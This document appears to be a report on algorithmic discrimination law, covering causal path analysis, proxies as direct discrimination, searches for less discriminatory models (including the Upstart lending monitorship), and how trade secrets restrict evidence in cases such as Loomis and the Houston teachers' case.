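Causal path analysis divides a disparity among the routes by which a characteristic can affect a decision. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2024) draws these routes as arrows. One runs straight from the characteristic to the decision. Another runs from the characteristic to something like creditworthiness or qualifications, then to the recorded data and on to the decision. Deleting the characteristic removes only the direct route.

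In a model that simply adds up its inputs, each path contributes the difference between the groups in that feature multiplied by the feature's weight:

*contribution = (average for men − average for women) × weight*

Part-time work is 60 percentage points less common among the men and has a weight of −12.5 points, so it contributes −0.6 × −12.5 = 7.5 points, which is the whole gap in average scores. Suppose a second version of the model also adds half a point for each mark on a skills test, and men average four marks more. The test contributes another 2 points, bringing the total gap to 9.5. The employer may have a good defence for using the skills test but none for penalising part-time work.

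Features can also affect each other. Weerts and colleagues describe a model for hiring programmers that gives great weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject. Changing the subject on an application would barely alter the score. But people who study software engineering start programming earlier, so their subject raises their score by giving them more experience. The definition from Kilbertus and colleagues, which Weerts and colleagues discuss, would count this indirect effect, so under it the model could be discriminating through degree subject.

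Like counterfactual situation testing, path analysis depends on causal assumptions that the two sides may dispute. It also requires a judgement about which paths are fair, and the causal graph can reveal disagreement about this but cannot settle it. Lam observes that people who attribute group differences in qualifications to individual behaviour will see no bias in the path through qualifications, while people who attribute them to outside circumstances will see bias there.

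### What feature-importance scores leave out

Many software tools rank features by how much they influence a model's predictions. These rankings are a useful starting point but poor evidence of what causes a disparity.

Suppose the employer's file also records whether each applicant ever worked under 30 hours a week, and this entry always matches the one for part-time work. The model can put its 12.5-point penalty on either entry or split it between them without changing any applicant's score, so the importance of part-time work could be anything from zero to 12.5 points. Altering one entry at a time gives a result that depends on the same split. It also produces an impossible applicant, who has worked part-time but never for under 30 hours a week, so the investigator has to alter both entries together.

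Tracing a disparity to a particular feature is even harder with images. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect a prediction. Weerts and colleagues point out that a map which highlights a face does not show whether the model relied on skin colour or something else about the face. A proper test would need pictures that differ only in skin colour.

Importance scores also can't reveal a badly chosen label. In the health-care case, the hospital could have used a ranking to learn which diagnoses and past bills best predicted cost, but not to learn that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

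### When a proxy counts as the characteristic itself

The main British case on proxies is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), in which a council let people of pensionable age swim free. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, but she got in free and he had to pay, because women reached pensionable age at 60 and men at 65. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim of direct discrimination because his sex was not the council's own reason for charging him. The House of Lords, then the highest court, disagreed. According to XpertHR's *Gender-based criteria are directly discriminatory*, it asked whether he would have received the same treatment but for his sex.

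British courts now look for an exact correspondence between the criterion and the characteristic. As Weerts and colleagues explain, everyone the criterion disadvantages must belong to the protected group, but it need not disadvantage everyone in that group. The pool's rule met this test because it disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64. The hiring model fails it because 50 of the 400 applicants it rejects are men, so a woman would have to claim indirect discrimination.

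The European Court of Justice asks whether a criterion is inseparably linked to the characteristic, and its answers are harder to predict.

| Criterion | Case | Direct discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | *Dekker* (1990) | Yes, by sex |
| Marriage, where same-sex couples could not marry | *Maruko* (2008) | It can be, by sexual orientation |
| Country of birth | *Jyske Finans* (2017) | Not by ethnic origin |
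| Any visible sign of belief at work | *WABE* (2021) | Not by religion |
| Large, conspicuous signs of belief at work | *WABE* (2021) | It can be, by religion |

*WABE* suggests that EU law does not require an exact correspondence between a proxy and a protected characteristic. A ban on conspicuous signs also affects people who wear them for non-religious reasons, such as a large political badge, but the court gave weight to the fact that some religions require a head covering.

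A December 2025 judgment on a Danish housing law is more relevant to neighbourhood data. The law requires plans to reduce public family housing in certain deprived areas where "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half the residents for five years. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), explains that country of birth alone cannot establish ethnic origin. But a criterion that covers many ethnic origins can still be inseparably linked to ethnicity, and the documents behind a law can help to prove this link. According to *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025), published by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), the law is direct discrimination if it is based on the ethnic origin of most residents and treats everyone in these areas worse than people in comparable areas.

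The court left that finding to the Danish judges, although its adviser, Advocate General Ćapeta, had no doubt that the discrimination was direct. Eurojus' *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing* expresses the hope that the judgment definitively departs from *Jyske Finans*. That seems optimistic, because the court repeated that country of birth alone is not enough to establish ethnic origin.

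The ruling could help people whom a model penalises for their postcode. It suggests that the penalty might be direct discrimination if ethnicity was the reason for it, even if it also harms neighbours of other origins. For a learned model, the developer's notes may be the closest equivalent to a law's preparatory documents. Adding ethnicity to the model could also show whether postcode had any predictive power of its own, but the Danish case does not establish that a court would treat this as proof of the reason for the penalty.

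### The case for direct discrimination, and the objections

Much of the literature treats algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, call a narrow focus on that approach legally flawed and argue that some biases in frequently used algorithms might be direct discrimination. All three also worked with Weerts on the later paper, which sets out how to prove one kind of claim:

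1. The model contains a criterion, or a combination of features, that is inseparably linked to a protected characteristic.
2. That criterion had a significant influence on the claimant's worse result. It need not have been the main cause.
3. The deployer then generally has no opportunity to justify the result.

The result depends on what "inseparably linked" means. Weerts and colleagues think the cases require a deterministic link, which courts often test by asking whether the criterion would apply to the person but for the protected characteristic. Pregnancy meets this test because a woman would not be pregnant but for her sex.

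That test can easily classify too much as direct discrimination. Suppose a shop hires only people over 170 cm tall. A woman of 165 cm could plausibly argue that she would have been tall enough as a man, yet Sargeant and Magnusson use a minimum height as a standard example of indirect discrimination. If the test required certainty instead of probability, the height rule would remain indirect, but using a feature in a learned model would then rarely count as direct discrimination. Even "husband" in the Adult dataset would fail a strict test, because one woman is recorded as a husband, probably by mistake. A strict test would also let a deployer try to justify a 99% accurate proxy but not a 100% accurate one.

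*Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022) argues instead that direct discrimination occurs when the decision-maker regards someone's protected characteristic as a reason for treating that person badly. This would probably make Eastleigh's pool charges indirect discrimination, since the council cared about pensions and not sex. It would also rule out most claims of direct discrimination over learned models, unless the developer or deployer knew what a feature stood for and wanted the model to use it. The account is tidier than the case law, but it conflicts with the House of Lords' decision that motive is irrelevant.

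The argument of Adams-Prassl and his colleagues is convincing for features that law or language defines by a protected characteristic, such as a sex-based pension age or the category "wife", but much weaker for the loose mixtures of correlated features that learned models usually depend on. Weerts and colleagues describe the European case law as sometimes inconsistent, and they offer their tests as a way to find warning signs, not to certify that a model is lawful.

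### What the classification changes

If a proxy makes the discrimination direct, its accuracy is no defence. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the European Court of Justice stopped insurers from using sex to set premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims. An insurer that uses annual mileage instead may still charge men more, but it can try to justify mileage as a proportionate way to assess risk. The main exception is again age, because direct age discrimination can also be justified.

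Whether a claim is for direct or indirect discrimination also affects the evidence claimants need. A direct claim can succeed on how the model treated one person, but claimants will probably need to run the model or see its features. For an indirect claim, they must show that a group was disadvantaged, which they can often do from outcomes alone. Claimants can plead both in case they lose the argument over which applies.

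American law leaves less room for claims that using a proxy is disparate treatment. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that leaving pregnancy out of an employer's disability insurance was not sex discrimination, and Congress changed the law two years later. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company allegedly fired a 62-year-old worker to stop his pension rights from vesting. The Court held that this would not by itself be age discrimination, because those rights depended on his years of service. But it accepted that an employer might break the law by using pension status as a stand-in for age.

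American plaintiffs therefore need evidence of what the developer or employer knew, such as a memo showing that someone recognised a feature as a stand-in for race and kept it for that reason. This evidence has become more valuable as federal agencies abandon disparate impact. The applicants suing Workday already make a proxy claim about disability.

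## Justifications and less discriminatory alternatives

A deployer whose system disadvantages a group can still win the case by justifying the system. The deployer will usually argue that its model predicts accurately. The claimant's best reply is often to show that another model would work about as well and do the group less harm.

### What the deployer has to prove

Title VII requires an employer to prove that its selection method is job related and consistent with business necessity, but it defines neither phrase. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a North Carolina paper mill required general ability tests for its better jobs. To defend the tests, it compared its workers' scores with their supervisors' rankings of them shortly before the trial. The Supreme Court found the study inadequate. Nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had used, and the scores matched their rankings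 in only some groups of jobs. The workers studied were also experienced and mostly white, whereas many applicants were young, inexperienced and non-white.

Under EU and UK law, the practice is justified if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In *Bilka* (1986), the European Court of Justice said that a practice must meet a real need of the business and be suitable and necessary for meeting it. British courts also weigh the aim against the harm. *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012) concerned a legal adviser who was too close to retirement to finish the law degree that his employer had begun to require for its top pay grade. The UK Supreme Court sent the case back to the tribunal, which had not properly considered whether the requirement was necessary or compared its importance with the harm to older staff.

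An accurate model is suitable for its purpose, but it may not be necessary if a slightly less accurate one would do far less harm. Showing that a model is accurate therefore does less to justify its use in Europe than in the United States.

### Validation evidence

Validation means checking that a score predicts what the deployer needs to know. The faults in the *Albemarle* study have close equivalents in machine learning.

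The outcome a model predicts may be a poor measure of what matters. A hiring model that accurately predicts managers' past choices has the same weakness as the supervisors' rankings, and the health-care score predicted costs well but understated how ill Black patients were. Default, the outcome predicted in lending, is less controversial. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, explains that predicting default usually counts as a legitimate business need, although the limits of such needs remain unsettled.

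The validation sample may also differ from the applicant pool. A lender's sample leaves out everyone the lender refused, so if an old model refused many Black applicants who would have repaid, a new model can repeat the mistake and still look accurate.

Finally, a score that works overall may not work for every group. Suppose an employer tests a score on 1,000 current staff and counts how many perform well.

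| | High scorers who perform well | Low scorers who perform well |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 320 of 400 (80%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Women | 39 of 60 (65%) | 91 of 140 (65%) |
| Everyone | 359 of 460 (78%) | 291 of 540 (54%) |

The score does not predict how well women will perform, even though the overall figures look like good evidence for it. An employer that hired only high scorers would reject 70% of these women for no good reason.

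Some lenders use a weaker check. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors who work on discrimination in American lending. One lawyer's institution compares the default rates its model predicts for each race with past default rates, and considers the model low risk if it doesn't widen the past gap between races. This check may help show that the predictions are realistic, but it cannot show whether another model would serve the lender as well with a smaller disparity.

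### Why equally accurate models can differ in disparity

Two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for loans, and 300 of the men and 250 of the women would repay.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men who would repay but are refused | 50 | 60 |
| Men who would default but are approved | 50 | 40 |
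| Women who would repay but are refused | 80 | 50 |
| Women who would default but are approved | 20 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Men and women approved | 300 and 190 | 280 and 250 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.63 | 0.89 |

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a model with a disparate impact will almost always have a less discriminatory alternative, because different models can usually make the same kind of prediction with equal accuracy (multiplicity).

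Two equally accurate models can differ in value to the lender. Model B makes 20 more good loans than Model A and 20 more bad ones, so it earns less whenever a default costs more than a repaid loan brings in. The two sides should agree on how to measure performance before they compare models.

### How to search for an alternative

A search can follow these steps:

1. Choose the measures of performance and disparity, and fix the largest acceptable loss of performance.
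2. Divide the data into three parts, for training models, choosing between them and testing the final choice.
3. Train many candidates. Vary the features, the weight given to each training record, the approval threshold and the training objective, for example by adding a penalty for disparity.
4. Plot each candidate's performance against its disparity. Discard those that lose too much performance.
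5. Pick the remaining candidate with the least disparity, and check that it does not create a new problem for another group.
6. Compare it with the current model on the data set aside for testing.

Suppose a lender's current model is 82.0% accurate and the lender will accept a loss of one percentage point.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Ratio of women's approval rate to men's |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 82.0% | 0.72 |
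| Retrained with different random choices | 82.1% | 0.75 |
| Without postcode | 81.8% | 0.77 |
| Lower threshold for everyone | 81.2% | 0.83 |
| Small penalty for disparity | 81.3% | 0.86 |
| Large penalty for disparity | 79.9% | 0.93 |

The retrained model beats the current one on both measures, so the lender has little reason to keep the current model. The model with the small penalty also beats the one with the lower threshold. The candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier, where reducing the disparity further means losing some accuracy. The large penalty reduces accuracy too much, so the lender picks the model with the small penalty.

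On the test data, the current model is 81.7% accurate with a ratio of 0.73, and the chosen model is 80.9% accurate with a ratio of 0.81. The loss of accuracy is still acceptable, but the improvement in the ratio has shrunk from 0.14 to 0.08. This is common, because a search tends to pick candidates that did well partly by chance on the data used to compare them. If the lender then tried other candidates until one did well on the test data, that data would no longer be a fair test.

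Most of the practitioners Black and colleagues asked about their methods used a much narrower search, in which they removed one feature at a time and retrained the model. This search can miss a proxy when two features carry the same information. A few described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best.

### Limits on what a search can find

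A company searching for a less discriminatory model could always train one more, so it needs a reason to stop. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrained three common types of model thousands of times on public data about income, employment and mortgages. Disparity often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent on average.

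A real company doesn't know in advance how much its models will vary, so Hays and colleagues devised a stopping rule. After *t* models, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most:

*1 − [(t − 1)/α + 1]<sup>−1/(t − 1)</sup>*

Here *α* is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong, such as 0.05. Multiplying the result by the smallest disparity found so far gives an upper limit on the expected reduction in disparity from training another model. If the smallest gap in selection rates is 10 percentage points, the limit is 1.1 points after 60 models and 0.1 points after 1,000. A company can decide that 0.1 points is not worth the cost of another model, stop training, and show a court the calculation.

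Training cost about $0.00004 per model in these experiments, but each dataset had only 3,000 records. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions, which makes training more expensive and probably makes the models more alike. The rule also covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so a company could satisfy it without considering whether its models should predict a different outcome.

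Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, asked when accuracy and equal selection rates must conflict. Suppose 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people, so its approval rates are 60% and 40%. Refusing 100 of the reliable men makes both rates 40% and lowers accuracy to 90%. So if a lender's model is at most 90% accurate, some set of decisions is at least as accurate and has no disparity. In general, with performance measured as the true positive rate minus *λ* times the false positive rate, such a set exists up to:

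*U\* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (b₁ − b₂)*

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the two groups, and *b₁* and *b₂* are their repayment rates, with *b₁* the higher. The numbers of people who would and would not repay are *n₊* and *n₋*, and *λ* is the weight on wrong approvals. In the example, with *λ* = 1, the limit is 0.8, which corresponds to 90% accuracy.

This is a good answer to a lender who says that different repayment rates make its disparity unavoidable. But it does not show that anyone could build the better model, because choosing the right people requires knowing who will repay. Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. A company with full information about the population could still efficiently find a model that is very close to the least discriminatory one.

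Laufer and colleagues also show that an alternative can perform well on existing data without being useful for new applicants. For example, a rule could approve only the past borrowers who repaid, plus everyone in a new file of applicants. It would have perfect accuracy on the old file and no disparity on the new one, but it would be useless for the next applicant. They therefore want courts to ask whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to work on new people. A complex model that a claimant built after studying the deployer's data deserves particular suspicion.

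### The search on Upstart's lending model

Upstart runs an American lending platform whose model uses education as well as financial data. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that this could disadvantage Black borrowers. The three organisations appointed Relman Colfax to examine the model, which gave the firm access that claimants rarely get.

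Relman Colfax found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants' rate, which was its threshold for starting a search for a less discriminatory model. It tried many combinations of features and training settings, but would not recommend a model that performed meaningfully worse, created a significant disparity for another group or predicted another group's risk much less accurately.

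Upstart measures performance with a confidential error score that covers both default and early repayment. Relman Colfax estimated that the current model had about a 68% chance of scoring within 10 points of its average on new test data. The firm treated alternatives as good enough if their average error was no more than 10 points above the current model's, and compared two in detail.

| Change from the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
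|---|---|---|
| Error score | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, to at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. The profit estimates assume that the current model's predictions are correct, which favours that model. On a set of past loans, Model 2 identified defaulters just as well as the current model.

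The firm also trained an older pair of models to see whether small differences in error last over time. The less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The researchers had chosen which features to remove using data that included the later loans, which weakens this evidence.

### How much lost accuracy is acceptable

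Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes the impasse that followed when Upstart rejected the 10-point allowance. Upstart wanted to test the current model and the alternative on the same loans and measure the difference directly. If an alternative were five points worse on every set of test loans, Upstart's method would show a real loss of accuracy, but the alternative would count as good enough under Relman Colfax's method because the loss is within the current model's normal range.

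Upstart's method is better for deciding which model is more accurate, because a difficult set of loans affects both models. But a real difference in accuracy can still be too small to matter. Relman Colfax's allowance is a poor way to judge whether it matters, because the allowance shrinks as the lender tests on more sets of loans. With 15 sets instead of five, it would have fallen from 10 points to about five. A limit based on extra defaults or lost profit would be easier to defend.

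Relman Colfax warns that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative if it must exactly match the current model's performance, because they built the current model to do well on that measure. Black and colleagues heard the same complaint. One vendor described modellers who insisted that a change of 0.000001 in the area under the curve was meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they could not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity, which a court could fairly ask too.

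American law offers several standards:

| Source | How good the alternative must be |
|---|---|
| *Wards Cove* (1989) | Equally effective, taking cost into account |
| Uniform Guidelines on hiring | "Substantially equally valid" |
| Regulation B, before the 2026 changes | Able to achieve the business need reasonably "as well" |
| HUD's housing rule | Able to serve the defendant's interests |

When HUD adopted its rule in 2013 and reaffirmed it in 2023, it refused to require that a less discriminatory alternative be as effective as the challenged practice, according to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025). It asked only for evidence that the alternative was not hypothetical or speculative. In its June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department took the opposite position for employment. Under the European tests, a court can expect a deployer to give up some accuracy if doing so reduces harm enough.

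### The objection from *Ricci v. DeStefano*

A company that compares models' outcomes by race and chooses the model with the smallest gap is taking race into account. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court held that an employer may take race-based action to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable. New Haven lacked such a basis when it threw out its exam results. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, most searches for a less discriminatory model would be unlawful.

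*Ricci* itself does not go that far. The majority said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven discarded its exam results after firefighters had studied for the exam and passed it. Applicants whom a model has not yet scored have no result to lose, so choosing between models before launch looks much more like designing a test than discarding its results. Changing a live model for future applicants is also fairly easy to defend, but rescoring past applicants to change who got the job would come close to what New Haven did.

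The legal risk also depends on how a company uses group data. Comparing the outcomes of finished models is the safest method, since none of them uses race to score anyone. Training with a penalty for disparity is riskier because racial data shape the model, even if the model never receives an applicant's race. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans setting a different pass mark for each race. Title VII makes employers liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, and nobody can identify one without comparing outcomes by group. This is the best argument for allowing at least the comparison of finished models, though it does not settle the constitutional question.

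Fear of disparate treatment claims already limits how lenders search for less discriminatory models. Many lenders keep racial data away from the people who build models, according to Black and colleagues. One engineer described modellers who had to change a model without seeing the analysis that had found the problem. Another lender gives its modellers an automatic bias check but limits how often they can run it, in case repeated runs reveal applicants' race indirectly. These precautions make the searches slower and probably less effective.

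### Who has to search, and with what access

In the United States, the claimant has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, although the deployer has the data and the means to retrain its model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that comparing disparities during development is not a burden for companies. But lenders told Black and colleagues that they search for alternatives mainly because regulators examine them, and much less because someone might sue. Even when a search finds an alternative, executives can decide that it is not worth its cost. In Britain, an employer that never looked for a less harmful method will find it harder to prove that its own was necessary.

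A claimant who has only the deployer's decisions can show a disparity and perhaps point to a competitor's fairer product. With the training data, she can also build an alternative model if she can afford the computing and expertise. If she has the deployer's model too, she can change one part at a time and compare each version with the original on the same applicants, much as Relman Colfax did.

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheaper method for claimants who cannot get access to the deployer's model. The claimant trains as few as seven small models with different penalties for disparity and fits a curve to their performance and disparity. A formula then predicts the curve for models as large as the deployer's. If the deployer's model is far from the predicted curve, a less discriminatory model with the same performance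 should exist.

She would still need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data it was trained on. The formula covers only one measure of performance and one of disparity, and the researchers tested it on synthetic data, so a deployer could reasonably dispute a prediction about its own model. They suggest that a court that doubts the result could still treat it as a reason to order the deployer to disclose more.

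## How trade secrets, copyright and contracts restrict access to evidence

Lenders and employers often tell claimants who request their models or data that the material is proprietary. The word has no fixed legal meaning and may refer to a trade secret, a copyright or a contract clause, each of which restricts different people in different ways. Copyright can stop an investigator from copying a program but not from describing how it works. Trade secret law can stop an employee from describing how the program works, but not an outsider who worked it out independently.

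### Which right covers which item

| Item | Right that may cover it | What the right forbids | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Copyright, trade secret | Copying the code; taking or leaking it | Copyright does not cover the method |
| Model weights | Trade secret, perhaps copyright | Taking or leaking them | No person wrote the numbers |
| Training data | Copyright in texts and pictures, EU database right, trade secret | Copying the works or much of the database; leaking the collection | Nobody owns copyright in facts |
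| Features | Trade secret | Leaking the list | Application forms reveal many of them |
| Test results | Trade secret, copyright in the report's wording | Leaking the results; copying the report | Figures on disparity may be of no use to a competitor |
| Decision logs | Trade secret, perhaps EU database right | Leaking the logs; extracting much of the database | Applicants already know their own results |

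Copyright in a model's weights is doubtful because American courts require a human author, and a learning algorithm sets the weights. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, reports that a federal appeals court confirmed the human-author requirement in 2025. That case did not concern weights, but a vendor would struggle to show that a person wrote them.

The EU's database right lasts 15 years and protects investment in collecting, checking or presenting data. In a 2004 case about horse-racing data, the European Court of Justice held that the cost of creating data does not count as such investment. A credit bureau's collection may therefore qualify for protection, while a bank's log of its own decisions may not.

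### What counts as a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, both from 2016, use much the same test. Information is a trade secret if:

1. People who could use it do not generally know it and cannot easily find it out.
2. It has economic value because it is secret.
3. Its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

One part of a system can meet this test even if another part doesn't. If a bank prints its minimum credit score in every refusal letter, that threshold is not a secret, but the formula behind the score may still qualify.

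The second element deserves more attention in discrimination cases than it usually gets. A table showing that a model selects 50% of men and 30% of women could embarrass the model's vendor, but a competitor could not use it to build a better model. In 2025 a federal appeals court took a similar view of federal contractors' EEO-1 workforce reports. It held that the reports were not "commercial" information, so the government could not withhold them on that ground under the Freedom of Information Act.

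Texas open-records law requires "specific factual evidence" for a trade secret claim, according to the Texas Attorney General. A public body also cannot withhold a record just because it agreed to keep the record confidential.

Both American and EU law allow independent discovery and reverse engineering. If a score is a weighted sum of ten inputs, a tester can work out every weight from eleven well-chosen applications, provided the system returns exact scores. More complex models require many more applications. But a vendor can ban reverse engineering in its contract, and the EU directive protects only testers who have no valid duty to refrain from it.

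The American act's whistleblower exception protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. The EU exception covers anyone who reveals wrongdoing to protect the general public interest, so it can extend to disclosures to journalists. These exceptions help people who already have the information, but they do not oblige a vendor to give it to a claimant.

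### Why vendors prefer secrecy to patents

A patent gives an inventor about 20 years of exclusive use in return for publishing the invention, but vendors of scoring software have trouble getting one. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer is not enough for a patent. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", and the European Patent Office looks for a technical contribution. A better way to predict who will repay a loan could easily fail both tests.

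Even a valid patent would be hard to enforce against a rival that ran the method on its own servers. A trade secret has no registration fee and lasts as long as the information stays secret, so vendors are often better off choosing secrecy.

Stronger patents would be of limited help to claimants. Claimants usually need a particular lender's weights, training data or decisions, but a patent only describes a method in general terms.

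### The secret formula in *State v. Loomis*

The leading American cases on secret scores concern governments, because the Constitution bars the state, but not private companies, from taking someone's liberty or property without due process of law. The best known involves COMPAS, the risk-scoring program that ProPublica examined in Florida.

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included COMPAS charts that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the charts when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

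According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Northpointe treated COMPAS as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors or calculated the scores. Loomis could see only the scores and 21 questions with his answers, such as his 12 previous arrests. He argued that he could not check whether the scores were accurate, that they described groups rather than him, and that the program improperly considered his sex.

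The court decided that Loomis had seen enough because he could check the answers and argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong. This allows a defendant to find errors in the inputs but not in the formula. If the program had mistakenly given arrests twice their intended weight, Loomis could have confirmed every answer without finding the problem.

The court's reasoning about sex is even weaker. Loomis said COMPAS used sex as a risk factor. The state said COMPAS only compared each offender with others of the same sex. Because the formula was secret, neither side could prove its account, yet the court held that using sex made the scores more accurate. Scoring the same answers twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, could have helped settle the dispute. A change in the raw score would have supported Loomis, while a change only in the one-to-ten ranking would have supported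 the state.

The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores:

- They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.
- They may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision.
- They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

Reports that contain COMPAS scores must also include warnings that the formula is secret, that there is no validation study for Wisconsin, and that research suggests the program may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The warnings call for caution but don't specify how far a judge should discount a score.

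Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to let Northpointe file a brief.

*Loomis* is a narrower precedent than its reputation suggests. The sentencing judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, so the court did not have to rule on a case in which a secret score determined the sentence. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017) describes the case as partly an equal protection challenge, but the court noted that Loomis had not brought one, so it did not rule on whether a secret score that treats men and women differently violates equal protection.

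### The Houston teachers' scores

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in the Southern District of Texas took a stricter view of secrecy. From 2011 the school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories.

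If the standard error is 1.4 points, a teacher whose students fall 2.9 points short of average growth gets a score of −2.07 and the lowest rating. A teacher whose students fall 2.7 points short gets −1.93 and the next rating up. These ratings mattered because the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It reported that 20% to 25% of those teachers left in each of three school years.

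SAS kept the source code and other details of the method from the teachers and the district. The district did not check the scores or hire anyone to do so, and it admitted that teachers could not reproduce them. The union's expert could not reproduce them either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher would get.

Mistakes were also hard to correct. To change one teacher's data, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might have changed all the other scores. The judge concluded that no teacher could verify her own score without the data behind everyone else's.

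The teachers relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court held that this denied them due process. The Houston judge agreed that the teachers needed a chance to test their scores. The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The judge replied that "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

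The ruling came before trial and let only the due process claim continue. The judge rejected an argument that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. He also rejected an equal protection claim, which did not allege discrimination by race, sex or any similar characteristic. The case then settled, and the American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston, since the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the judge's standard. That is the union's account, but it is consistent with SAS's refusal to show the district its code.

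The two rulings are hard to reconcile. The best explanation is probably the Houston judge's, that the score in *Loomis* did not determine the result. It is still odd that a defendant facing prison could not insist on a score he could check when a teacher facing dismissal could.

Neither case is much help to someone rejected by a private bank or employer, because due process binds only the state. Even against an agency, the Houston remedy can end the use of a secret system without showing discrimination claimants whether the system treated one group worse than another.

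### The case for secrecy and the replies

The main argument for secrecy is that it protects investment. A vendor may spend years collecting data and refining a model that a rival could copy in seconds. If anyone could obtain the model just by filing a lawsuit, vendors would have less reason to build good ones.

This is a strong argument against publishing a model but a much weaker one against showing it to a claimant's expert. A rejected job applicant does not compete with the vendor, and a court can issue a protective order that limits what her expert does with the material. The vendor still bears some expense and some risk of a leak, even if the claimant has sued only the employer.

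Vendors and public bodies also worry that people will manipulate scores once they know the formula. *Accountable Algorithms*, by Kroll and colleagues, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Scholarship Reporter* summarises, gives the example of tax cheats who learn how the authorities choose whom to audit. The problem is more serious for features that applicants can easily change, such as keywords in a résumé, than for those they cannot, such as an old default. If a credit score rewards paying bills on time, a lender should welcome people doing so to raise their scores. As with copying, the risk comes mainly from publishing the formula.

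Kroll and colleagues have a better argument against demanding source code, which is that it is often unnecessary for showing that a process is fair, because other methods can do so, and often insufficient, because code is complex. The name-swap tests and the Facebook experiments support the first claim, since they needed no code. Code matters more when the dispute is about whether a program does what its maker says. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's crime laboratory to show a defence expert the code of its DNA program, and the expert found an undocumented step that left some data out of the calculation.

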